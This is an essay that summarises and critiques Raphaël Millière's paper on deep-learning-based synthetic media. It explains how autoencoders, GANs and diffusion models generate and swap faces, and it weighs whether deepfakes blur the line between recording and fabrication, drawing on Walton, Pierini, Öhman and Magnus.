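# Raphaël Millière's "Deep Learning and Synthetic Media": what deepfakes are and why they matter

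## What the paper asks and how it classifies media

Deepfakes are videos, images and sounds that people make or alter with deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. In *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (2022), Raphaël Millière asks whether they are a new kind of media or only a cheaper and faster way to make existing kinds, such as doctored photographs, film effects and electronic music. He argues that they are new because the way people produce them cuts across the usual distinctions between recording something, altering the recording, and inventing something outright.

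Millière is a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the mind. He wrote the paper at Columbia University, where he was a Presidential Scholar from 2020 to 2023, and he has taught at Oxford since 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Raphaël Millière* page. The journal *Synthese* published the paper on 20 May 2022 in a collection of twelve articles, *Designed to Deceive? The Philosophy of Deepfakes*. In *Deepfakes*, his introduction to the collection, the editor Dan Cavedon-Taylor takes the central question for philosophers to be whether deepfakes are anything new. Millière treats this as a question about kinds of media, whereas most of the other contributors approach it through knowledge, harm or law.

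Millière deliberately leaves deception aside. Other philosophers had already written about impersonation, false news, ruined reputations, and face-swapped pornography and the gender inequality it feeds. Some, particularly Regina Rini and Don Fallis, had written about how deepfakes affect the value of recordings as evidence. Millière calls these concerns "significant, and warranted".

### From "deepfake" to DLSAM

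The word "deepfake" comes from the screen name of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake". In late 2017 he posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. The journalist Samantha Cole wrote about him for Vice on 11 December 2017, and by 24 January 2018 she was using "deepfake" as a common noun, as the Wordorigins entry *deepfake* (2026) records. Between those two articles, other Reddit users built FakeApp, a simple program for making such videos, and according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, fake porn enthusiasts were soon making their own. In February 2018 a post on the blog Lawfare applied the word to sound and still images as well as video.

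By the time Millière wrote, "deepfake" could mean a face swap, any video in which deep learning had altered a face, or any sound, image or video manipulated with deep learning. He found no single clear definition, so he mostly avoided the word and used "deep-learning-based synthetic audiovisual media", or DLSAM, instead. This term doesn't imply deceit, and it covers the colouring of old films and the cleaning-up of noisy speech as well as celebrity deepfakes.

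Later work partly supports his view. For *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed publications using a language model, and checked by hand the cases where its reasoning and output disagreed. They found no clear definition in 167 of them. Of the other 659, which defined the term explicitly or implicitly, 95.3% included the transfer of one person's identity onto another, and only 5.9% included invented people (a paper could count under both). This may suggest that the word is less loose than Millière feared, at least among researchers, since nearly all of these papers agree on the core case. But it also means that the usual definition leaves out much of what he wanted to discuss, including the photorealistic faces of nonexistent people that are central to his argument.

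### The archival and the synthetic

Millière defines audiovisual media as sounds, still images and moving images that people produce to deliver auditory or visual information for communication, art or entertainment. He classifies them by their etiology, or causal history, rather than by how they look or sound.

Millière first divides media into hand-made and machine-made. Hand-made media include paintings, symphonies and the phenakistiscope, a spinning disc whose drawings appear to move. Machine-made media come from devices such as cameras and computers, whose core mechanism is not, or not merely, hand-operated.

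Millière then divides machine-made media into archival and synthetic. Archival media are raw photographs, videos and audio recordings. They must depend counterfactually on the real objects or events that bring them about. This means that if those objects or events had been different, the recording would have been different too, even if the intentional attitudes (beliefs, desires and so on) of every human involved in producing it had stayed the same.

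Photographs pass this test and paintings fail it because the test holds the maker's attitudes fixed. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, use the example of an ancestor who frowned for her photograph. Had she smiled, the photograph would have looked different. If the photographer had wrongly believed that she was smiling, the frown would still have appeared on the film. A careful painter's portrait would also have looked different had she smiled, but only because the painter would have noticed the smile and formed a different belief about her face. If the painter's belief that she frowned is held fixed, the portrait shows a frown whatever she did.

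Millière says this property corresponds "more or less" to what the philosopher Kendall Walton called transparency. In a 1984 essay, "Transparent Pictures", Walton argued that we see objects through photographs of them, much as we see them through mirrors, telescopes and microscopes, but not through paintings, however realistic. He meant literally that a person who looks at an old photograph of a dead relative sees that relative, though indirectly. Cohen and Meskin explain that he had two grounds for this. Photographs vary with the scene without anyone's intentions mediating the variation, and they preserve real similarities, in that things we are apt to confuse in a photograph tend to be alike, as in ordinary vision. Millière notes that Vivian Mizrahi has since made the same case for raw sound recordings.

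Many philosophers have found transparency implausible. Cohen and Meskin object that seeing an object requires a process that carries information about where the object is in relation to the viewer. A mirror carries this information. But if someone walks across a room holding a photograph of her grandmother, the grandmother's direction and distance from her change while the picture stays the same. On their view, then, no one sees the grandmother through the photograph.

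It seems to me​

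## How generative models make media, and how that differs from editing

Most of the media in Millière's category come from deep generative models, which are neural networks trained on many examples to produce new samples that resemble them. Millière explains the idea with a 512 × 512 pixel colour image. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the whole image needs 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. With these numbers as coordinates, every possible image of that size is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions.

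Almost all of that space is noise. If someone picked the numbers at random, the result would look like static on an old television, and the chance of getting even a vague picture is absurdly small. Photographs of the real world occupy a tiny region, and within it a person can get from one photograph to similar ones by changing a few things, such as the brightness or the angle of a head. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that data like these lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. (A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, which is why latitude and longitude are enough to locate any place on it.)

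A generative model learns coordinates for images, something like latitude and longitude. In Millière's notation, the training images are samples from an unknown, complicated probability distribution X over ℝⁿ, where n is 786,432 in the example. The trained generator maps points from a simpler distribution Z over ℝ^q, where q is usually smaller than n, to points in ℝⁿ that resemble the training images. Z is the model's latent space. To make a new image, a program draws a point from Z and computes the generator's output for that point.

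### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

When Millière wrote, the two main designs were the variational autoencoder and the generative adversarial network, or GAN.

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a training image and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, which together define a distribution over possible codes. The program draws one code from this distribution, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between that image and the original. It also penalises distributions that stray far from a simple fixed one, called the prior. Without this penalty, the decoder might produce meaningless images from codes unlike those of the training images. With it, the decoder can produce a new image from a code drawn from the prior, without using the encoder.

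A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns latent codes into images, using codes drawn at random rather than produced by an encoder. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more of them. As the discriminator improves, the generator must produce more realistic images to keep causing errors. By 2022, GANs trained on faces could produce high-resolution, photorealistic portraits of people who never existed.

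### A face swap, step by step

The original deepfakes used an autoencoder for a different purpose. Millière lists three stages (extraction, training and conversion) and mentions that the two people's faces share an encoder. The decoders are also needed to explain how one face replaces the other. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe them in *DeepFaceLab*, a paper on the face-swapping program of that name.

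In the extraction stage, the program finds the face in every frame of both people's footage and marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these to rotate, scale and shift each face into a standard position, and another network separates the face from any hair, fingers or glasses in front of it. The star and the stand-in don't need to make the same expressions in their footage.

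During training, DF, the simpler of the program's two arrangements, sends both people's faces through the same encoder and intermediate layer. Each person has a separate decoder, so one decoder learns to rebuild only the star's face and the other only the stand-in's. Because both people share the encoder, its codes tend to capture what the two sets of faces have in common, such as a smile or a turn of the head, while each decoder supplies one person's looks.

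The swap happens at conversion, when the program encodes a frame of the stand-in and runs the code through the star's decoder. This produces the star's face with the stand-in's expression. The program then reverses the alignment to put the face back in the frame, matches the colour to the surrounding skin, blends the edges and sharpens the result.

DF doesn't carry over enough of the lighting from the stand-in's scene, so Petrov and colleagues also offer an arrangement called LIAE, which has one shared decoder and two intermediate layers. One layer codes both people and the other codes only one of them. The decoder receives two codes side by side, and which layer the second code comes from determines whose face comes out. In their tests, LIAE lowered the average error in head pose from 1.12 to 0.91.

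### Cost, quality and continuity

Millière's central question is whether these media are new or only cheaper to make, which he calls the Continuity Question. Lower cost is the most obvious change, but he gives it the least weight.

In 2017 a person needed some knowledge of programming and deep learning to make a deepfake. By 2022 phone apps could change someone's apparent age or gender with a tap, with much of the computing done on the companies' servers, and DeepFaceLab required no coding. For one comparison, Petrov and colleagues trained a small model for at most three hours on a single consumer graphics card, though its output was only 96 pixels square. Cinema-quality video takes more work, since DeepFaceLab can use up to about 100,000 images and Petrov and colleagues encourage users to finish the video in ordinary editing software.

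The price and the skill required have fallen further since. In July 2026, Google began letting users of its video editor change a background or improve the lighting by asking in plain language (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). In November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version of the underlying model that costs 30% less.

Millière accepts that none of this alone undermines the existing categories, since making photographs easier to doctor doesn't make the results a new kind of media. Digital retouching in the 2000s was also faster and easier than painting over negatives, but he thinks this comparison understates what deep learning has added.

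Deep learning also improved quality. For *The Irishman* (2019), Martin Scorsese and Netflix had the effects company Industrial Light & Magic make Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci look younger. The effects team studied the actors' old films, shot the scenes with a three-camera rig, and used software to detect small differences in light and shadow on the actors' skin. They then replaced the faces frame by frame with younger computer-generated ones. By the time of Millière's paper, several deepfake makers said they had produced better effects than those in blockbuster films with a few hours' work at home. They were judging their own work, and a home-made swap starts from footage that someone else has staged, lit and shot. But Industrial Light & Magic took the work seriously enough to hire one of them, known on YouTube as Shamook, in 2021.

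Millière also gives an example from outside film effects, a 2021 documentary about the late Anthony Bourdain that used a clone of his voice to read aloud an email he had written to a friend. Critics didn't notice until the director mentioned it. By contrast, professional animators still struggled to make human figures that viewers could mistake for real footage.

Better results don't obviously make a new kind of medium, even when no older method could match them. Footage that makes De Niro look younger belongs to the same category whether or not it is convincing. Millière seems to agree, since in his conclusion he describes the gains in both cost and quality as "incremental improvements".

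Millière puts more weight on how the models work. Someone who cuts an object out of a photograph, or adds a laughter track to a video, makes separate changes with one result in mind. A latent space comes from learning the distribution of all the training data, so it isn't tailored to any one result. Moving in small steps from the code of one face to the code of another produces decoded images in which the first face turns smoothly into the second. Millière says image-editing software cannot make this kind of continuous transformation.

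Older tools also allow continuous changes, so it is too strong to claim that continuity sets generative models apart. A brightness control is continuous, and so is the camera angle in a 3D scene. One of Millière's examples is a red car that rotates smoothly while everything else stays fixed, but animators could do that long before deep learning, once someone had built a 3D model of the car. Editing software can also fade one portrait into another, but the picture halfway through is a double exposure, while the midpoint of a path between two faces in latent space is usually a third plausible face. A more defensible claim is that generative models allow continuous changes whose intermediate steps still look like real images, and that they do so for features nobody has modelled by hand.

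Even this version fits some deepfakes better than others. In a face swap, the stand-in's expression in each frame determines the latent code, so nobody picks a point in latent space. Millière counts traditional deepfakes among the products of variational autoencoders, but Petrov and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained mainly to reconstruct faces, and they mention no prior that could be sampled to generate new faces.

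### Can a model learn separate controls?

Moving smoothly through latent space is not much use to an editor if it changes a person's age, hair and background together. Millière therefore relies on disentanglement, in which each direction in the space controls one attribute that people can name. A user could then have one slider for age and another for the angle of the head.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model cannot learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

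A small case shows why. Suppose that a set of pictures varies in only two ways, the size of a square and its shade, and that two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, control them. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables. A model that uses u₁ and u₂ as its latent dimensions can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that uses z₁ and z₂. But changing either u₁ or u₂ alone alters both the size and the shade. A method that has only the pictures can't tell which pair it has found. The theorem generalises this to any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to remix them so that the overall distribution stays the same while every new variable depends on every old one.

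This leaves open whether the assumptions in existing methods are good enough in practice. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven fairly simple datasets, using six variants of the variational autoencoder. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (how hard training pushes towards disentanglement) together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The later journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures don't always classify the same representations as disentangled.

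Millière's paper doesn't cite this result, but much of his claim is compatible with it. A latent space can be smooth and still thoroughly entangled, so the theorem doesn't affect the smooth paths. It does rule out getting separate controls from images alone, but not getting them in other ways. StyleCLIP, one of Millière's main examples, can add glasses to a portrait of Bertrand Russell in response to the word "glasses". It relies on a model trained on images paired with text, and the text is a form of human supervision.

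The result counts against the idea that a model that learns the distribution of images automatically sorts them by attributes people recognise. Millière concludes that any feature of the output can "in principle" vary continuously. In practice, someone first has to identify the feature through labels, captions or design assumptions, and then keep other features from changing with it.

### Diffusion models and continuous control

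Millière mentions diffusion models only briefly, as one of the methods that achieved equally impressive results for more varied subjects or at higher resolutions. Within a few years, diffusion models had overtaken GANs. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, October 2025) describes large text-to-image diffusion models as "the backbone of modern image editing".

To train a diffusion model, engineers add known amounts of noise to real images and train a network to remove it. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, gradually producing a picture. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, credit these models with stable training and high-quality samples. GANs are harder to train because two networks have to improve at a similar pace, and Petrov and colleagues had to counter this instability when they added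 a GAN to their face-swapper. Diffusion models also worked well with text prompts, so a user could ask for almost any subject instead of choosing a model trained on faces or cars.

Continuous control was harder to achieve in diffusion models than in GANs. In the basic diffusion design, the starting noise has as many dimensions as the image, so it doesn't provide the compact space in which researchers had found directions for age or pose. A written instruction isn't a good substitute, because "make her older" doesn't specify how much older. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes continuous, fine-grained control over particular attributes as a major remaining challenge, and notes that some earlier methods were precise but worked only in the latent spaces of GANs.

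Researchers have been adding the sliders back. One approach trains a small add-on to the model for each attribute. According to *SliderEdit* (2025), many such methods need new training for every attribute, some change several attributes together, and some degrade after multiple edits. In *CompSlider* (2025), Zhu, Duarte and colleagues likewise found that adjusting one attribute after another caused unintended interactions, and they built a model that sets several sliders at once.

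Kamenetsky and colleagues looked for separable directions in the numerical codes that represent the words of the prompt, leaving the diffusion process unchanged. They then moved a chosen word's code along one of these directions to strengthen or weaken an attribute. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) describes face-editing work that returned to older models, connecting the latent spaces of GANs to diffusion models. This suggests that the GAN spaces still had something the newer models lacked.

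Researchers were still working on continuous control in late 2026. *Measured Sliders* (2026) trains controls for properties that software can measure in the finished image, such as brightness and colour temperature, with an objective that also keeps the other measured properties constant. *SliderEdit++* (2026) aims to make existing sliders smoother, more consistent and more independent of one another. Continuous control therefore still exists, but largely as something researchers add to the model. This makes it a weaker basis for a general distinction between generated and edited media than it seemed in 2022, when the main examples came from GANs.

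### How Millière's forecasts turned out

Millière expected realistic and coherent video at relatively high resolution in the "short to medium term", beyond face swaps in existing footage. Models can now do this. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model that generated video with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, although OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026. In December 2025, Runway released Gen-4.5, which produces photorealistic video from text (Runway, 2025). According to 杨's *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (2026), MAGI-2, a Chinese model released in November 2026, makes high-definition clips of up to 30 seconds with sound for half a yuan per second.

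Millière thought video synthesis could be reduced to finding a path through the latent space of a fixed image generator, if content and motion were properly disentangled, and he expected this method to matter. OpenAI instead described training on large-scale video data as a major milestone towards models that understand the physical world.

Millière also thought it plausible that anyone would eventually be able to make or modify any audiovisual media "in very fine detail" just by describing it. Google's Gemini Omni, released in 2026, comes close for video. In earlier video models, a character's identity tended to drift over successive revisions. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* reports Google's claim that the new model kept it consistent. By November, users could make clips of three to 15 seconds and revise them turn by turn without starting again (Oberoi, 2026, *Google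 announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

Some of the remaining gap was Google's choice. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, it said that it was still testing how to let users change the speech in a video responsibly. The "very fine detail" is more doubtful, since researchers are still building sliders, which suggests that words aren't enough.

Millière's boldest forecast was video that people could steer in real time, like a video game. In 2022 he cited a synthetic tennis player that a user could move around the court with a keyboard. In August 2025, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that generates a navigable world from a text description, at 24 frames per second and 720p. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents a successor that adds sound and greater realism and can start from text or an image.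 Starting from an image comes close to Millière's suggestion that people would one day animate a photograph and control it live.

Genie 3's interactive worlds are probably the best evidence for Millière's view that deep learning would produce new kinds of media. A conventional game draws its images from objects and rules that its designers specified. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of the scene. It generates each frame as the user steers, using the description, the previous frames and the user's actions. No one has recorded or edited the resulting video.

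But the worlds don't last long. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that Genie 3 stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory went back about one minute. Genie 4 supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, and Google DeepMind warns that objects and visual details can drift as the user moves through a scene.

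## Whether generated media blur the line between recording and fabrication

Millière's central argument is that deep learning makes his categories of media hard to apply. This goes further than saying that deep learning creates new kinds of media. A world generated by Genie, for example, could be new and still fit his category of synthetic media.

Millière distinguishes two readings of the Continuity Question. The epistemic reading is weaker and concerns what viewers can know. Viewers increasingly mistake generated faces for photographs, but their mistakes don't show that the categories themselves are flawed, and Millière points out that older methods fooled people too. He is interested in the ontological reading, which concerns what these media are.

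Millière's argument relies on a distinction between partially and totally synthetic media. Partially synthetic media alter a recording, either as a whole (such as by brightening a photograph) or in one place (such as by pasting a hat into it). Totally synthetic media, such as animated films, don't directly incorporate any recording, although recordings may have inspired them. He initially counts face swaps as partially synthetic and GAN portraits of nonexistent people as totally synthetic.

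Millière doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An item's etiology, or causal history, determines what kind of medium it is.
2. The traditional categories assume that an item either incorporates a recording or doesn't, and that a recording either merely captures a scene or has something added to it.
3. Many DLSAM don't fall clearly on either side of these divisions.
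4. So the categories shade into one another, and these media fit better on a continuum.

### A face generated "from nothing"

A GAN's generator learns from real photographs and, Millière says, recombines their properties, so a GAN portrait may not be totally synthetic even though nobody photographed the person in it. How much this matters depends on how closely a given output follows the training data. A model that overfits, or memorises its examples, may produce a near-copy of one of them. No robust method rules this out, so nobody can tell in advance how closely a generated face will resemble a real photograph.

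Diffusion models can memorise too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and produced 500 images from each caption. They found about a hundred near-copies of training images, including photographs of real people. This is a low rate, especially since they had picked the images the model was most likely to memorise. In 2025 Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models learn to make good images well before they start copying, and that copying starts later when the training set is larger. Near-copying can therefore happen, but it is probably not typical of generated portraits.

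The broader claim is that every generated face inherits something from its training data. A painter who has studied thousands of portraits also inherits a good deal from them, and Millière's definition allows totally synthetic media to take inspiration from recordings. He therefore needs to explain how recombination differs from inspiration. He could say that the old portraits influence the new one through the painter's beliefs, while the model's training is mechanical. This difference is real, but it doesn't mean that the generated face contains a piece of any photograph.

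Millière writes cautiously that there is "a sense in which" such images are "not quite totally synthetic", though he also says that DLSAM never come from a vacuum. Cavedon-Taylor makes the claim stronger by summarising him as holding that deepfakes are "never wholly fabricated". A portrait can draw on real photographs and still show a person the model has wholly fabricated, just as a novelist can invent a character from habits she has noticed in her friends.

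### A photograph of Bertrand Russell

Millière uses the StyleCLIP portrait of Russell to argue in the other direction. The picture looks like an edited photograph, which would be partially synthetic, but a model generated all of it.

The method depends on inversion. Take a photograph x and a trained generator G, which turns a latent code z into an image G(z). A program searches for the code whose image differs least from the photograph:

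z* = argmin D(x, G(z)), taken over all codes z,

where D measures the difference between two images. To add glasses, the program shifts z* in a direction that corresponds to glasses and generates a fresh image from the new code.

In the original photograph, Russell is holding a pipe. In the inverted version, the pipe is gone and the lighting, hair, eyes, nose, ears, lower face and neck have changed slightly. StyleCLIP's edits start from the inverted version. Someone who adds glasses in Photoshop normally keeps most of the original pixels, whereas the GAN version contains no part of the original. Millière therefore finds it "somewhat misleading" to call the result only partially synthetic, and says one couldn't accurately call the inverted image a photograph of Russell.

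Millière's own test for archival media, whether a different scene would have produced a different picture, seems better than checking whether pixels survive. Resizing a photograph can change every pixel in it, as Millière acknowledges in a parenthesis, but nobody thinks a resized photograph is totally synthetic. If Russell had frowned, the search would probably have settled on a frowning face, whatever the operator thought. So the inverted image still carries information about his expression, but little or none about the pipe, because a model that can't produce the pipe would give much the same picture if he hadn't had one.

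The example also doesn't cover all deepfake editing. A face-swapping program puts a generated face into a recorded frame and leaves most of the frame unchanged. Cavedon-Taylor's summary suggests that local edits in general reconstruct the entire image, but Millière says this only of many of the best methods available when he wrote.

### A phone photograph with invented detail

Millière's remaining case is about the line between archival and synthetic media. Many phones use deep learning to remove noise from photographs, brighten dark scenes, blur backgrounds or increase resolution. He grants that cameras have always processed what their sensors record, but these systems add details the sensor never captured.

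Millière's main example is super-resolution, which enlarges an image and fills in the missing detail. A model that makes an image four times as wide and four times as high has to replace each pixel with sixteen. Many different sets of sixteen would shrink back to the same original pixel, so the low-resolution image can't determine which set is right. The model picks one that is plausible given its training photographs. Even when engineers shrink a sharp image themselves, and so know the right answer, the model practically never reproduces the original exactly.

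In 2023, for example, a Reddit user shrank and blurred a picture of the moon until the fine detail had gone, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room, and photographed the monitor with a Samsung Galaxy phone. The photograph had crisp craters. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and enhances its detail. The craters looked right, but their detail can't have come from the blurred picture.

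In August 2025 Google put a generative diffusion model in the camera of its Pixel 10 Pro to fill in detail at very high zoom. Google designed the feature not to alter people, and the phone also saves a version without the generated detail. These precautions make sense only if there is still a useful difference between the two versions, whatever we call them.

The archival test also distinguishes details the model recovers from details it invents. Suppose a distant sign has an 8 on it, and a 3 would have produced the same sensor data. The model then draws the same digit either way. If it draws an 8, the picture is accurate, but it doesn't record the 8. Other details may be present in the sensor data but hidden by noise, and a model that brings them out does reveal something about the scene. Millière allows for this kind of recovery, but a viewer can't tell from the finished photograph which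 details were recovered and which were invented.

### Dependence on millions of other scenes

Millière uses Walton's term "contact" for the relation between an enhanced photograph and its scene. He says this contact is partly mediated by the contact between millions of training photographs and their own scenes.

But his archival test requires a recording to depend on the scene it records, and contact with other scenes isn't enough. The model that sharpened the sign depends on a vast number of other signs, none of which shows what is written on this one. A GAN portrait is even further from meeting the test, since there was no sitter. It depends on the training faces collectively. If one person in the training set had smiled instead of frowning, the portrait would hardly have changed, but if all of them had smiled, it would almost certainly be smiling.

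Photography had a case like this long before deep learning. In the 1870s Francis Galton made composite portraits by exposing one photographic plate to a series of faces. Each composite depended mechanically on every sitter, but the face in it belonged to nobody. People didn't give up the distinction between recording someone and not recording them because of these pictures.

Millière can reply that edge cases were exceptions in traditional media, whereas deep learning makes them common. He already acknowledges some of these exceptions, including collages that leave every source photograph intact and a composite portrait from 1860 with Abraham Lincoln's head on John Calhoun's body. He may well be right that such cases are now common, and that would be a good reason to stop relying on the old categories in practice. But he also calls his taxonomy a heuristic, and finding more exceptions to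 a rough guide is less dramatic than the "genuine paradigm shift" in his conclusion.

### Do we see Tom Cruise?

Walton already allowed that transparency comes in degrees. On his view, a black-and-white photograph is less transparent than a colour one, and an overexposed photograph is less transparent than a well-exposed one. When someone prints two negatives together, the viewer is still in contact with each scene the camera recorded, though not with the combined scene, which never happened.

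Millière applies this to a video in which a deepfake maker has given an actor Tom Cruise's face. His answer to whether we see Cruise is "Not quite", though he adds that it's complicated. The face reflects Cruise's features because the autoencoder learned them from genuine photographs of him, and the creator's beliefs about Cruise don't shape it as they would shape a painting or a 3D model. Millière therefore thinks the video is not completely opaque. More surprisingly, he says the same of a GAN portrait of nobody in particular.

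His answer is simpler if one asks about each feature separately. The body and the room depend on the scene the camera filmed, and the expression depends on the actor's expression in that scene. The shape of the face depends on how Cruise looked on other occasions. Nothing in the video depends on Cruise doing what he appears to do, since he wasn't there. On this approach, an image can be archival in some respects and synthetic in others without either category being vague.

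This seems to be the best alternative to Millière's continuum, but it works better for some images than for others. Someone can cut a darkroom composite along its seams, at least in principle, but an enhanced photograph has no seams. A single pixel's value may depend on both the scene and the training data, and there may be no sensible way to separate their contributions. Millière's continuum fits such cases well, since "more or less archival" may be the most anyone can say about them.

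Walton also warned that manipulated photographs can appear transparent in respects in which they aren't, and Millière thinks the realism of DLSAM makes this worse. Knowing the person pictured doesn't seem to protect viewers much, judging by Kramer, Jones and colleagues' (2025) *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

### What the maker intends

Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, gives the maker of a deepfake a much larger role than Millière does. A picture's standard of correctness determines what it is right to see in it. In a photograph that is whatever the camera recorded, and in a drawing it is whatever the artist meant to draw. Pierini argues that deepfakes belong with drawings, because making one involves a similar degree of intentional control. Cavedon-Taylor explains that in a face swap, the standard for drawings applies to the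 altered region, while the rest of the frame keeps the standard for photographs.

Pierini's view is mostly compatible with Millière's claim about Cruise's face, though it appears to contradict it, because the creator's intentions can determine whom a video depicts while the training data determine how the face looks. If a creator misremembers Cruise's nose, the video will still reproduce the nose in the footage, as Millière would expect. If the creator collected footage of a lookalike by mistake, the face would depend on the lookalike, but on Pierini's view the video would still depict Cruise, because that is whom the creator meant to show.

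Pierini's thesis is relevant to Millière's argument but doesn't answer it, because a theory of whom a picture depicts doesn't settle whether recordings and inventions form a continuum. Pierini's mixed standard does give some support to classifying images part by part. He cites Millière in a note, but only to compare their ways of dividing local from global media, and says that his own takes account of how standards of correctness are distributed.

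*Depiction and synthetic images*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard. A user who asks for a city at dusk may get an image of a recognisable bridge she has never heard of, so she can't have intended to show it. The paper considers three responses: adopting a theory of depiction that doesn't rely on intentions, adopting a different theory that does, or concluding that synthetic images depict nothing.

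In a 2022 paper in the same *Synthese* collection, Carl Öhman asks whose likeness appears in a deepfake. Cavedon-Taylor reports that Öhman rejects the view that it is a person's likeness if and only if the model trained on photographs of that person, and that he also rejects letting facial-recognition software decide. Öhman thinks the answer depends on why someone is asking. A school that used to be a hospital is the same building to someone trying to find it, but arguably a different one to someone who wants to know what happens there. Likewise, a video might count as showing a politician if the worry is damage to her reputation, whatever the model trained on.

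Öhman's view counts against inferring Cruise's presence directly from the training data. Millière doesn't quite make this inference, and his main claim is about the kind of medium, so Öhman again disagrees with him only indirectly. Even on Öhman's view, the source photographs can still matter for some purposes. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that an image can be "of us" in two ways, and that making pornography from someone's photograph requires their consent just as using their likeness does.

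### Images made from prompts

A text prompt does not clearly make the generated image depend on the user's beliefs, even though the user describes what she wants. Magnus (2023) shows this with an example in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*. He asked Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat, and it produced a fair likeness. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face had no effect on the generated face. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would have shown this, and the generated nose would probably have looked different.

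Magnus considers several objections to the comparison with photography. Users often generate many images and choose among them, so their beliefs influence which image they keep, but he took the first result. The engineers' beliefs affected the software, but those beliefs were about algorithms and data, not about Lincoln. The training data probably included some paintings of Lincoln, but someone could train a model on photographs alone. He therefore counts the generated image of Lincoln, like a photograph, as independent of beliefs.

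Magnus thinks photographs and generated images differ in the kinds of mistake people can make with them. Walton had imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene. No one's beliefs affect the description, yet reading it isn't seeing. Walton argued that this is because readers confuse things with similar names, such as a house and a hearse, while people who look at things confuse those that look alike, such as a house and a barn. An image generated from a prompt is open to both kinds of error. When Magnus asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture didn't look much like Lincoln. In an earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, he reports that "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. He concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

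Magnus doesn't discuss Millière, but his argument partly supports Millière's. Both hold that a generated image can be independent of its maker's beliefs and still fall short of a photograph. But verbal errors can explain the shortfall only where there are words, and neither a face swap nor a phone's zoom needs a prompt. The nose example has the same limit as the Cruise video. It shows that the picture depends on how Lincoln generally looked, but it doesn't connect the picture to any occasion on which he sat for it.

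### Whether causal history is the right criterion

All of this assumes that media should be classified by their etiology, or how they are produced. Millière admits that his answer "largely depends" on the choice of criteria. DLSAM don't look or sound clearly different from older media, and people use both to communicate, deceive and entertain. Cavedon-Taylor finds the appeal to etiology plausible because philosophers often use it to distinguish drawing from photography.

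Even so, a different causal history doesn't always make a different medium. Digital cameras replaced chemistry with electronics, and most people still called the results photographs, although Magnus notes that the philosopher Christy Mag Uidhir disagrees. Millière treats the difference between analogue and digital as cutting across his categories, so he needs a reason to give more weight to learning from training data. The best reason is probably that a digital sensor preserves a picture's dependence on its scene, while a generative model replaces some of that dependence. But this reason relies on the distinction between recording and inventing, so it can't also be a reason to abandon that distinction.

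Crippen (2023), in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, argues that what an artefact is depends largely on how people use and understand it, not just on its physical causes. A plaster cast of Trajan's Column is a mechanical trace of the original, as a photograph would be, but few people think they see the column itself when they look at the cast. He attributes the difference to what casts and photographs mean to people.

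As evidence, Crippen describes showing people two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. When asked who was in the paintings, they said Jesus, but with the stills they mainly tried to name the actors. He takes this to show that people treat photographs as showing whoever was in front of the camera. They may have answered this way partly because film actors are famous and painters' models usually aren't.

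Although Crippen seems to reject Millière's view when he says that deepfakes have a "sheen of transparency" without being transparent, he also calls them partially transparent and places them between paintings and photographs. He expects most people to find a hidden-camera recording of an intimate moment worse than a deepfake of it, and a deepfake worse than a cartoon. But he is describing how people experience these images, whereas Millière is describing how machines produce them.

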